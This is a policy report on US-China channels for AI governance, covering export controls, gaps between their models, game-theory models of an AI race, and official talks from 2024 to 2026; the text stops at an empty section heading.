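# US-China cooperation on AI governance: channels between governments, companies, researchers and civil society

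## The two countries, their rivalry in AI, and the kinds of contact between them

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, company policies and international agreements through which people try to control how others build and use artificial intelligence. The United States and China matter most to it because most of the world's progress in AI comes from these two countries, as Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) note in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. Their governments treat AI as a contest, but they also talk to each other about its dangers. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026, and one result was a promise to communicate better about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

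When reporters asked Trump on 13 September whether the industry needed stricter rules or a slower pace, he said "whoever wins AI wins" (News, *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China*, 2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of "superintelligence (SI)", which has been his administration's official term for AI since September and does not imply machines that surpass humans. Xi had taken the other side at a conference in Shanghai in July, where he praised open-source models and a "symphony of international cooperation". *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (The Daily Jagran, 2026) sets out both positions. Each suits the country behind it, because the US, as the leader, has less to gain from common rules and China, as the follower, has more to gain from sharing.

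The two countries share more concerns about AI than their speeches suggest. Siddiqui and colleagues read 44 policy and company documents from both countries in the original languages and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. They deliberately left out international declarations, so these were concerns that each side had written down for readers at home. But they collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which was one of their main American sources.

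### What cooperation can mean

People use the word "cooperation" for anything from a single meeting to a treaty with inspectors. Each step along this range takes more trust and leaves each side less free to act, though governments can skip steps.

The least demanding kind of contact is dialogue, in which delegations meet and explain their views, as American and Chinese officials did in Geneva in May 2024. Neither side has to change anything afterwards, but the participants learn how the other side thinks and whom to call.

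Exchanging information means telling the other side something it would not otherwise know, such as the result of a safety test or that a system has gone out of control. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The channel is still mostly a plan. The Straits Times described an agreement in principle to explore the idea, and reported in November that it remained unclear what the channel would cover and how it would work.

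In parallel promises, both sides commit to the same thing but neither checks the other, so one side can break its promise and the other may never find out. Biden and Xi made such promises in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Companies can make them too. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the same corporate safety pledges as American developers, although the Chinese government did not join the statement that other governments issued there.

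Acting together means joint work, such as engineers from both countries testing the same model together. There is no public record of the two governments doing such work on AI. The closest example is a 2024 United Nations resolution on AI that the United States led and China co-sponsored. Siddiqui and colleagues cite a case of joint work from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety to prevent accidental detonations.

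The highest form of contact is a verified agreement, in which each side accepts limits and lets the other check compliance. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites to confirm that the weapons had been destroyed. The United States and China have no such agreement on AI. One would be hard to write because a trained model is a file, which is harder for inspectors to find than a missile.

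The order does not always hold. The two presidents made their nuclear promise in 2024, almost two years before their governments agreed even in principle on a way to exchange warnings.

### Tracks, laboratories and universities

Diplomats classify contacts by how official the participants are. Track 1 refers to official talks between governments. Track 1.5 meetings mix outside experts with officials attending in a private capacity. Track 2 meetings are unofficial and bring together experts, former officials and scientists, usually hosted by a think tank or university. An example of Track 2 is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere.

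Lab-to-lab contact, meaning direct contact between AI developers in the two countries, also matters for AI. So does academic exchange, which covers joint papers, visiting students and researchers, and shared reviews of the science.

| Kind of contact | Authority | Secrecy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | Participants can commit their governments | Closed talks, after which each side publishes its own account | Slow, and hostage to other quarrels, but quick once the leaders want a result |
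| Track 1.5 | Officials cannot commit anyone, but they report back | Usually off the record | Months to arrange |
| Track 2 | None; participants can only advise | Private discussion, often with a public statement at the end | Easy to convene, slow to affect policy |
| Lab-to-lab contact | Companies can commit only their own staff and products | High, because of trade secrets and the law on exports and competition | Potentially hours in an emergency |
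| Academic exchange | None | Low, since researchers want to publish | Months for a paper, years for a degree |

People who can speak for their government tend to be less free to speak candidly. An official with instructions has to follow them, while a retired general can suggest an idea over dinner without binding anyone to it. The track labels are also imprecise. Siddiqui and colleagues count Henry Kissinger's 2023 conversation with Xi about AI as Track 2, though Kissinger, a former secretary of state, was talking to a sitting head of state.

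### Who sits on each side

In the US, the White House sets policy, and its Office of Science and Technology Policy advises on technology. The Treasury is involved because it runs much of the economic dialogue with China. Newsquawk's *US President Trump on China's President Xi visit* cites a Politico report in which four people said the proposed incident channel would run between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. Both men are known as trade negotiators, an unusual background for handling a warning about a rogue AI system, but they already know each other.

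The US Department of Commerce has several roles that are in tension. It promotes American technology abroad. IANS's *US 'very substantially' leading China in AI* reports that in September 2026 the department and the White House science office hosted a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, which China attended and which ended in a consensus statement on emerging technologies. Through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department also writes and enforces the export controls that the Chinese government most resents. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves.

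CAISI tests Chinese models as well as American ones. It found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu AI (which now trades as Z.ai), let the model help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. CAISI did not need China's help for this because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Chinese testers cannot do the same with the leading American models, whose parameters stay on their developers' servers.

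In China, the Foreign Ministry conducts the diplomacy and led the delegation to Geneva. The Cyberspace Administration regulates what AI services may show the public and keeps the register where developers must list their models. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and writes rules on research ethics, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees technology companies and much of the work on industrial standards. The Communist Party has authority over all of them, and its Central Committee called in 2024 for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. China has no single counterpart to CAISI, but the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of universities and state institutes, has filled part of the gap since early 2025.

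Chinese officials and experts also tend to worry about different things. Fakti's *US and China enter new phase of AI battle*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times, describes experts who think AI is unlikely to overpower a state that can shut off the network and electricity. They also suspect that Western talk of doom is meant to slow Chinese companies down. They take cybercrime, malicious code and biological weapons seriously, so it is easier to start a conversation about those subjects.

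The most important US developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, keep their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) closed. Asia Times (2026) singles out three of their Chinese rivals, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, for a series of cheap, strong models in 2026. Chinese developers have mostly released their models with open weights. American companies accuse some of them of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

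Chinese universities and think tanks are closer to the state than most American ones. Chinese law puts the president of a public university under the leadership of the university's Party committee, and the heads of about thirty leading universities hold vice-ministerial rank. Many think tanks belong to a ministry, a Party body or a provincial government. Others are led by former officials. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, founded Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which takes part in unofficial dialogues with Americans on AI.

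American think tanks are not fully independent of government either. The RAND Corporation relies largely on federal contracts, and think-tank scholars move in and out of government with each election. But American scholars can safely publish more than Chinese scholars can. Analysts at Fudan University's AI governance centre wrote that the value of the Beijing summit of May 2026 lay in sustained dialogue and not in immediate breakthroughs. An American scholar could have written the same and then safely attacked the president's whole China policy.

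A Track 2 meeting with Chinese participants is often closer to Track 1.5 than it looks from the American side. An American's remarks there have a good chance of reaching a Chinese official. Chinese participants may be giving a personal view, stating a rehearsed position or testing reactions to an idea, and the listener has to guess which.

### American controls on chips

Training and running frontier models takes large numbers of specialised chips, and the best come from the American company Nvidia. The main American tool for slowing Chinese AI is therefore export controls, which restrict the sale or transfer of goods and knowledge abroad. They are also the main grievance Chinese officials raise at any meeting. Siddiqui and colleagues date the semiconductor controls to 2020, in Trump's first term, and count four expansions under Biden.

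The US has since tightened some of these rules and loosened others. In November 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer is located. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that this requirement remained in force after a May 2025 decision not to enforce a broader Biden-era rule, and BIS (2026) confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026. According to another law firm, Baker McKenzie, officials stopped presuming from 15 January 2026 that they would refuse licences to sell China certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, and began to judge applications case by case. For these licences, BIS required an independent laboratory to test every shipment, buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users, and applicants to list remote users in China and seven other places.

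Remote use was the main weakness in the export controls. The controls apply to chips that cross a border, so a Chinese company could still train a model on restricted chips by renting time on a server in a third country. On 16 November 2026 the administration announced a rule that, according to The Straits Times, aims to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centres abroad, a potential loophole in the controls on direct sales to China. The Chinese government threatened countermeasures the next day. Two days after that, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In its account of the meeting, China called for coordination on AI safety but did not mention chips.

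Domestic politics makes the subject even more sensitive. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November amid reports that linked him to a suspected Chinese spy, then returned with Trump's backing. Congressional committees summoned him for early December to ask whether sensitive technology had reached China illegally. The Free Press Journal's *'We Want To Protect Our Geniuses'* reports that Trump wants to keep Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chips out of China but would accept sales of older ones.

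### How far apart the models are

Analysts estimate the gap between the two countries indirectly, by checking how much earlier the best closed models, which are American, reached the same score as the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses this method with an index of test scores from the firm Artificial Analysis. It puts the gap at almost ten months for a DeepSeek model from December 2024 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in 2026.

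The smallest gap by that measure is 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched the score of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. The gap has narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months since the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai and MiniMax began releasing models close behind the leaders.

The research group Epoch AI has its own index, which combines many tests into one score. In May 2026 it reported that the lag had averaged four months since January, or eight points on the index, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months as of October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

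These estimates are less certain than they look. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's general ability to an American model of December 2025 and its cyber ability to one of February 2026, so by that measure China is closer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite. The estimated gap also depends on the questions used. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Part of that difference is probably because developers can prepare a model for public questions. None of these comparisons include the stronger models that American companies keep in-house, so the gap between the laboratories may be larger than the gap between their products.

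Even so, all of these counts are under a year. Trump told Fox News on 27 September that the United States was "about maybe a year and a half up on China", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump confirms meeting with Anthropic's Amodei, repeats dismissal of AI fears*, and on 29 November he spoke of being ten years ahead. He cited no measurement for either figure. The ten-year figure was about Nvidia's chips, where the American lead is large. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, rated Trump's January claim to be leading "by a lot" half true, because experts put the lead in models at a few months.

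The size of the American lead affects whether cooperation is worth the trouble. Trump argues that new regulation would let China overtake. If the lead were eighteen months, the figure he gives, American developers could spend six months on safety and still be ahead, which weakens his argument. If it is three or four months, they could not slow down for long and stay ahead unless Chinese developers slowed too, which would take some kind of agreement.

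## What rivals gain and risk when they share work on AI safety

An agreement between the United States and China to slow down together would last only if both resisted the temptation to break it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows when they would give in. In the simplest case, each country decides once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to develop AI carefully or to race. Careful development includes spending months testing a model and fixing the problems found, and racing skips that work.

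### Two games with numbers

Each number in the table is an outcome's overall value to the country making the choice. The two games differ only in what a country gets by racing while the other is careful.

| This country's choice | The other is careful | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Careful (both games) | 3 | 0 |
| Racing (stag hunt) | 2 | 1 |
| Racing (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 |

The stag hunt is a game named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's hunters, who can bring down a stag together but will chase a hare if they doubt that the others will hold their places. Suppose two governments face a similar choice between being careful and racing. A careful government gets 3 if its rival is also careful and nothing if the rival races. A government that races gets 2 if its rival is careful and 1 if the rival also races. If a government thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, care is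 worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so care is the better choice when p is above one half. At p = 0.6, care is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6, while at p = 0.4, care is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4. If both governments are careful, neither gains by switching alone, and the same holds if both race.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if p is the probability that the other government takes care, racing brings 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p, which is always 1 more than the 3p from taking care. Both governments therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had taken care.

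How much talks can achieve depends on whether the rivals are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a meeting that raises each side's estimate of the chance that the other will cooperate from 0.4 to 0.6 can change what both do, even without a signed agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same meeting changes neither side's choice, because a government that is sure its rival will cooperate still does better by racing.

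Other cases fall between these two. If racing alone is worth T, care is the better choice when p is greater than 1/(4 − T). At T = 2.5, a government needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will take care, and at T = 2.9, about 91% sure. Once T reaches 3, care is never strictly better, however much a government trusts its rival.

### What decides which game it is

How much a country loses by being careful alone depends on the size of its lead. In the stag hunt, a country far ahead might get a payoff of 1.5 instead of 0 for being careful while its rival races, and being careful would then be better than racing whatever the rival did. With a lead of a few months, a payoff of 0 is more realistic.

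The follower's position can be more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they know how to make it safer. A follower that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up. A follower that is close behind and very hostile will deploy it before it is safe for a chance of winning, so the danger to both states falls if that follower draws level. If the model is right, American export controls could do harm by keeping a hostile China close behind, where it feels it has to gamble.

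People in laboratory experiments behave similarly. In the two-player game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, a safe move takes a company forward by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, and the unsafe move also earns more in every round. Its only drawback is a private risk of disaster that grows over the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe move, and that players also responded to their opponent's earlier moves. Volunteers have much less to lose than governments.

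The more likely a government thinks a disaster is, the less winning is worth to it. Suppose the payoff of 4 for betraying a careful rival in the prisoner's dilemma leaves out the chance of a disaster that would wipe out the winner's gain. If a government puts that chance at one in four, the expected payoff is 3, and the government no longer gains by betraying its rival. At one in two, the expected payoff is 2, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

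A more detailed model gives much the same pattern. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, have two firms choose their speed of development at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace g. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The outcome depends on how large that risk is:

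- Below (1 − g)(α − β), where α measures how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit and β how fast its rival's progress lowers it, racing is stable and lasting joint restraint is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both stable, as in the stag hunt.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and unconditional racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the borders lie at 0.5 and 1. At 0.9, the danger is nearly high enough to rule out racing. But a firm with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.3448 from racing at once and 0.3396 from slowing down against a rival that never does, and this 1.5% difference is enough to keep it racing. Fudenberg and Koh designed the model for companies but think it may also fit the United States and China.

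The two governments may not agree on how dangerous AI is. Many Chinese experts doubt that AI could overpower a state that controls the electricity supply, and Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears about AI. If one government sees a stag hunt and the other a prisoner's dilemma, the second will race, and the first will race too if it understands this.

Governments can also misjudge each other's intentions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to the paper, China may feel compelled to race if the story is widely believed, even if it is not racing now. In the stag hunt, American officials who believe p is low will race, and Chinese officials who see them racing will lower their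 own estimate of p.

### Why checking matters, and how it can backfire

Countries face the choice repeatedly, and a government that sees its rival racing can respond by racing too. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a country that breaks an arrangement to develop AI carefully gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, instead of 3 every round. If d is how much the country values the next round compared with this one, keeping the arrangement is worthwhile when d is at least one third, assuming the rival notices a breach after one round. If noticing takes two rounds, d has to be at least 0.58, and if it takes four, 0.76. So even fairly patient governments can fail to cooperate if they would detect a breach too late.

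AI companies often keep their strongest models in-house for a while, so rivals may learn of their progress late. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, restraint is harder to sustain when each firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint holds only if the delay before rivals find out stays below a certain limit.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to model how long a pause between two rival countries could last. The follower starts six months behind and draws 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Fewer ideas spread as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed work could reach the level where the leader stopped. By month 24 this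 would take only 5.74 months. As the time to react shrinks, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring, and after month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

In Gan's model, if both countries commit to matching amounts of safety research and can verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5, because the research makes cooperating worth more and cheating worth less. Gan assumed the payoffs behind all of these dates, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than the number of months.

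Governments could work up to monitoring by first sharing more information. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that states exchange the locations of major AI data centres and updates on what their unreleased systems can do. These exchanges would prepare states for verification and help each side judge how close the other is to a dangerous system.

Openness can also make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states competing for a dangerous military technology, with and without knowledge of each other's abilities. In the model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically to win. Openness is safer overall, except when a small lead almost settles who wins. American and Chinese officials can already see from public tests that the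 race is fairly close, so the information that could alarm them is about models that companies have not released.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) also models a bargain in which the follower promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards for coming first are high, it works only for some sizes of gap between the two.

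### How faster development can cancel shared safety work

Suppose the US and China share effective safety research, and that building a much stronger model takes 10 steps, each with a 2% chance of disaster without that research. The total risk without it is about 18% (1 − 0.98^10). If the shared research halves the risk of each step to 1% and developers still take 10 steps, the total falls to just under 10%. But if they use the extra safety to take 20 steps, the total is about 18% again. They would get twice as far for the same risk, which has some value, but nobody would be safer. With 15 steps the risk would be 14%, so some of the safety benefit would remain. With 30 it would be 26%, which is higher than if the research had never been shared.

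Economists call this risk compensation. Drivers who wear seat belts may drive a little faster, which usually cancels only part of the safety benefit. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains why competition can cancel all of it, using a model by the political scientist Robert Trager and four co-authors. In the model, each company chooses how much safety to give up for performance. A safety breakthrough makes systems safer at every level of performance, but companies can then trade the added safety for more performance to beat their rivals.

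Companies stop trading safety for performance when more performance becomes too expensive to buy. A company already at that limit cannot go faster, so any safety improvement lowers its risk. The model therefore implies that small safety breakthroughs help most when companies are reckless, and can achieve nothing when companies were holding back out of caution. Modeling Cooperation notes that a breakthrough could raise the total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that are very unlikely to hold.

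A newer estimate is less pessimistic. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three labs in one country, starting from a scenario in which racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall to 63%. Instead, the labs raise the share of computing power they use for making models more capable from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across all the improvements Gan tried, including this one, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

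The labs race mainly because getting ahead improves their odds of winning a commercial prize, and also because each bears only part of the danger it creates. In Gan's model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the accumulated danger by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs, this threshold is about 8.3%, and 7.5 points of it come from the contest for the prize. If the labs decided together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%, because moving at the same speed leaves their odds of winning unchanged.

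In the stag hunt, research that cuts the danger of racing from one in two to one in four raises the value of racing alone from 2 to 3, which removes the reason for care. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a lower risk at any given level of recklessness makes racing easier to sustain. But faster growth of safety knowledge favours restraint in the same model, because a company then loses less by staying within safe limits. Rivals therefore gain more from sharing work that speeds up careful development than from sharing work that makes careless development less dangerous. Research often does both, and nobody has a good way to tell in advance which effect will be larger.

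### Four risks and four kinds of joint work

These models treat safety research as a single thing, but some kinds are much riskier to share than others. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four ways in which joint work could hurt a country:

- It could push forward what AI can do everywhere. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, improves safety and also makes models perform better.
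- It could help the rival more than it helps the country itself, and so close the gap.
- It could expose secrets about other technology. A team that estimates how much damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure may need to know that infrastructure in detail.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then rated four areas of research against each risk. Verification means methods for confirming a developer's or state's claims about its AI systems. Protocols are written procedures and standards, and infrastructure covers shared computers and software for safety research.

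| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

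Protocols are the safest work to share because they consist mostly of what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's models. The remaining problem is political, since states and companies have used international standards bodies to promote their own technology and could use a joint protocol for the same purpose.

Verification suits cooperation between rivals for a similar reason. An inspector can confirm a claim about how much computing power a training run used without learning how to train a better model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with cameras of an agreed resolution. Building and using the tools carries risks, however. Designing a check into a chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip, and an inspector in a data centre may see how its owner protects it. A rival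 who helps write the software could also leave a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Infrastructure is riskier to share because it serves many purposes. A computing cluster for safety experiments can also train a dangerous model, and shared software may reveal something about the national systems it builds on. The testing software that governments already publish carries little of this risk.

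The risk of sharing evaluations is harder to judge because it depends on the test. A test for false or biased answers reveals little, but a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains specialist knowledge about such weapons. Testers also look for ways to get the best performance from a model, and those methods can be useful to developers. Asking a model to "think step by step", for example, improved results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their models.

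These grades are informed judgements, not measurements. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so the grades may reflect a Western government's worries more than a Chinese one's. Bucknall and colleagues also left the benefits for later work. The benefits matter when judging protocols, because a document that records only what both sides know is safe partly because it changes little.

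### What 44 documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues started from the subjects that both countries already write about. They used 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. The Chinese documents included state and Party texts, 13 company documents and two draft laws by scholars. Most of the American documents came from the executive branch, and three came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Saad Siddiqui was also a lead author of the study of the four risks, so the two studies are not fully independent.

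Researchers read each document line by line and labelled every relevant passage by the risk or governance method it dealt with, using labels adapted from AGORA, a collection of AI rules at Georgetown University. The labelling produced 241 Chinese and 189 American passages. Two of the researchers then independently rated the overlap on each subject and settled their differences by discussion. They rated the overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if the two sides agreed in part but with key differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

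| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; attacks on a model to find its faults |
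| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The "moderate" rating can hide a large difference. Both countries worried about AI and chemical weapons, for example. In the American documents, the concern was how much a model would add to what an attacker could already find on the internet. A Chinese government-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese draft safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but a later draft removed the reference. American documents favoured outside audits because the auditor is independent, while a white paper from the Chinese company Alibaba recommended a neutral third party for companies that cannot do the testing themselves.

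The ratings depend on the coders' judgement. The researchers flagged doubtful cases and an editor checked samples, but they did not calculate how often two coders agreed, so another team might have sorted some subjects differently, especially those near the edges of "moderate". Documents also show what a government says it will do, which may differ from what it enforces.

A larger problem is that the collection, made in April 2024, is out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many from the Biden order that has since been revoked. Its revocation ended the duty to report the training of very large models, the main American counterpart to China's register of algorithms. The overlap on licensing and registration is probably weaker now, and so is the overlap on bias, since the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing references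 to misinformation and diversity from the government's AI risk framework.

Other subjects have fared better. CAISI still tests models for cyber and biological dangers. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, as Gan describes it, commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties or limits on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race, but it does bring outside auditing back into American policy.

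Chinese policy has moved closer to the American concern with catastrophe. In September 2024 the standards committee that had dropped the reference to weapons published a broader AI safety framework that covers weapons and loss of control, and it issued a revised version a year later. China also made labels on AI-generated content compulsory in September 2025, while American companies' 2023 promise to develop such labels was voluntary. A repeat of the study today would probably show more overlap on dangerous capabilities than in 2024, even though the two governments' general statements about AI have grown further apart.

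### Which subjects are safe to share

Ordinary product standards are both technically safe to share and politically easier to agree on. Both countries want AI systems that work reliably and tell users what they are dealing with, and writing tests for these qualities gives away almost nothing. Companies that sell abroad also benefit from having one set of tests. But this work does little to prevent the disasters described in models of an AI race.

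Joint research on verifying computing power carries fairly low risk. Of the four areas, it does the most to change each side's incentives, because it shortens how long one side could cheat before the other noticed. But limits on computing power were among the subjects with weak overlap, and American export controls have made chips the most contentious subject between the two governments. Engineers could still develop verification methods long before the governments agree on any limits.

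Tests for biological and cyber dangers fall in between. The two sides could agree on which dangers to test for and which results should stop a release without showing each other the test questions. Bucknall and colleagues point to early experiments with secure computing environments that let evaluators run a test while keeping their data private. Joint testing inside one country's laboratory would be much harder to accept because it gives a rival access to the model.

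Sharing work can be risky even on subjects where the two countries strongly agree. Both like the idea of using AI to improve safety, and documents from both give the example of AI that protects computer systems. The American version was a plan to have AI find and repair weaknesses in government software. A tool that finds weaknesses works equally well for someone who wants to exploit them, so a country that shared it would also be giving the other a means of attack. Sharing the repairs is safer, as long as everyone installs them before an attacker works out what they fix.

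## Government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

Even the safest joint work needs officials who can agree to it, and American and Chinese officials had no regular meeting on AI for most of the past three years. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 and did not hold official talks again until September 2026, in New York. The talks then sped up, largely because Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and each meeting gave their officials a deadline.

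The two governments usually publish separate summaries of a meeting, called readouts. It is fairly safe to treat a point as agreed if it appears in both. A point that appears in only one may be wishful thinking, or a concession that the other side would rather not publicize at home.

### Geneva and the gap that followed

The Geneva meeting on 14 May 2024 fulfilled a promise Biden and Xi made near San Francisco six months earlier. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, four other Chinese agencies played supporting roles, including the Cyberspace Administration and the technology ministries.

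China put a regional desk in charge of the talks, not the officials who usually negotiate on AI. Geopolitechs infers that the Chinese government saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with the US, much as it had once used climate talks. The American side treated the AI talks as a specialised channel for security risks.

In its readout, the US called the talks "candid and constructive" and described open channels on AI risk as part of managing competition responsibly. It also said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. In its own readout, China called the talks "in-depth, professional, and constructive", presented them as follow-up to what the two presidents had agreed, and objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. China wanted the United Nations to take the central role in governing AI, which the US did not endorse.

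The Geneva talks produced no joint statement or shared project. The promise about nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024 was more specific than anything the delegations had announced. The two governments agreed to hold a second round but had not held it when Biden left office.

Many people then expected Trump to restart the talks. Geopolitechs describes his administration as lukewarm, and its dealings with China over AI were mostly about chips and computing power. The Geneva talks did not oblige either government to keep meeting, so the channel lapsed without either side cancelling it.

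### Beijing, May 2026

According to Mitchell (2026), in *AI Race May Be on the Docket for Trump's Meeting With Xi*, both governments were weighing official talks on AI a week before Trump flew to Beijing. The pace of progress in American models had become harder to ignore. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that Anthropic's model Mythos was a sudden jump in ability, and he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months.

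The Chinese government announced a result first. On 19 May the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement at that point, and the two Americans who discussed it on television did not fully agree.

Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, meaning limits that keep AI from doing serious harm. He said he wanted some, but that it was hard to propose them to a competitor: "It does not really work that way too much." Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two "A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models.

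The two governments also gave the dialogue different purposes. Bessent focused narrowly on who must not have the technology. Guo spoke of jointly promoting AI development and governance for the good of humanity, which is broad enough to include Chinese access to American technology. The governments did share one concern, about terrorists and criminal gangs, as South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) pointed out.

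### New York and Washington, September 2026

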